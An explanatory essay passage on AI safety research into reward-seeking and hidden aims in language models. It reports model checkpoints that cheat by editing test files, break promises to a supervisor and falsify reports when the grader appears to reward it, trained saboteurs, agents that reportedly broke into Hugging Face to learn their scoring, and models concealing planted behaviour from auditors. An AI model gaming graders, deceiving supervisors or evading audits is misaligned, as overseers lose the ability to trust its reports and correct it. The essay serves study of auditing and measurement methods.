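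An automated audit can miss a model even when its sabotage is overt. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations.

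### Looking for the aim in ordinary training

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately planted the behaviour. A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. Doing what the grader scores highly earns reward on almost any task, so ordinary training might also produce an aim like the one Marks and colleagues planted. Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal does not rule this out for networks that have already learned from human text.

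*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which a model could do without any idea of a grader, for example by learning to skip difficult tests as a fixed trick. A reward-seeker will behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

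Language models had already shown signs of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model, a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved late in its training, answers 4. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

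Single cases like these don't show how strong the tendency is. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. However, a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

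### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, much as Marks and colleagues had done. The documents described what the grader likes but were not meant to show any model acting on it. The researchers did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. In one test that used a prompt, GPT-5.5 concluded that the researchers were checking whether it would side with users, and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

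Most of the preferences were about harmless points of style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. Suppose a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, since graders are supposed to reflect what users want. Or reading about comprehensions in the documents may just have primed it to use them.

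This problem appeared in the researchers' early experiments. They trained each model to please one authority and expected it to respond most to documents about that authority. But the models responded about equally to documents about any of the authorities. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it wrote comprehensions.

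The solution was to make the authorities disagree. The researchers train two copies of a model. One reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other reads the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of answers that use comprehensions. Suppose the first copy uses them in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%. The gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. If the documents only made comprehensions come to mind, both copies would use them more and the gap would be about zero.

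The researchers repeated this with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with an invented EU law that they expected to matter little.

### Results by model and stage of training

The researchers examined four checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a run that trained o3 for capability without any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority the documents set against the grader. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed much less. Getting better at absorbing documents should have widened those gaps too, so it is unlikely to explain the growth by itself. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some others.

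The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

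The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that it had been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means.

The study also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on programming tasks with a reward for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The table gives these models' gaps on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, alongside o3's gaps on the promise.

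| Model | Choice | Gap in the grader's favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Break or keep a promise | 16 |
| o3, late checkpoint | Break or keep a promise | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | Comprehension or loop | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | Comprehension or loop | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Comprehension or loop | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | Comprehension or loop | 15 |

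The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had used, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit test files. Redwood had also independently judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training method many times before the measurement worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, they could not be sure whether its behaviour didn't depend on what its grader rewards or the method had failed.

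### A familiar goal with senseless results

A language model that adds chocolate to hummus because its grader rewards it has a familiar goal, even if the recipe looks senseless. Anthropic's researchers compare their model to students who give the answer a teacher will mark as correct while believing a different one. Anscombe's listener, who can't understand why anyone would want a saucer of mud for its own sake, would understand a cook who adds chocolate because the judges like it.

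A reward-seeker would be a helpful assistant if its grader were good, but with the planted biases it would avoid sending people to a doctor. The Llama researchers' test questions for this bias included one from somebody who had been vomiting blood for two days.

Seeking a grader's approval is a stranger goal when there is no grader. Students usually want good marks for the sake of something else, and they stop guessing what the teacher would like after they leave school. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake has nothing definite to pursue once nobody is grading it, so its behaviour is hard to predict. A model that seeks approval to protect some other goal, perhaps by avoiding changes to itself, would have no reason to keep pleasing graders that could no longer affect it. The researchers' measurement can't distinguish between these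 two kinds of model.

Nobody could have spotted this aim by reading the reward function. OpenAI wanted o3 to do its tasks properly and rewarded it when a grader approved the result. When the grader is right, a model that aims to do the task properly and one that aims for approval get the same reward. In CoinRun, designers could separate the agent's two possible goals by moving the coin. More varied tasks may not separate the two aims here, because the models would act differently only where the grader is wrong, and there training favours the one that aims for approval.

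### What planted aims can show about natural ones

A planted aim gives auditors a known answer to check their methods against. The model made by Marks and colleagues also shows that one aim can produce dozens of odd habits and extend to new ones. It does not show how often such aims arise by themselves.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn in AuditBench that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, while a natural tendency might be more spread out. Some planted behaviours are also weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their planted behaviour both on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and much more often than the original model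 did.

The hiding may be shallow too. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained ordinary Llama to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday requests. When asked directly, the imitators admitted to the planted behaviour 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the models they imitated. The 65% figure uses the checkpoint at which each imitator admitted to the behaviour most often, but the imitators seem to have picked up the behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it. The researchers add that no existing model with a planted behaviour reliably evades audits strategically, for example by recognising a test and behaving well until it is over. Successful audits of these models are therefore weak evidence that audits would work on a capable model that did.

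Højmark and colleagues also depend on planted aims, because they checked their measurement on three models, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right authority for all three. On three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training, and accept that all three models may have learned only surface patterns.

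The results for Redwood's models and o3 are better evidence about the aims models develop naturally, because nobody had trained those models to care about a grader. Redwood rewarded its models only for passing tests, and their gaps still grew.
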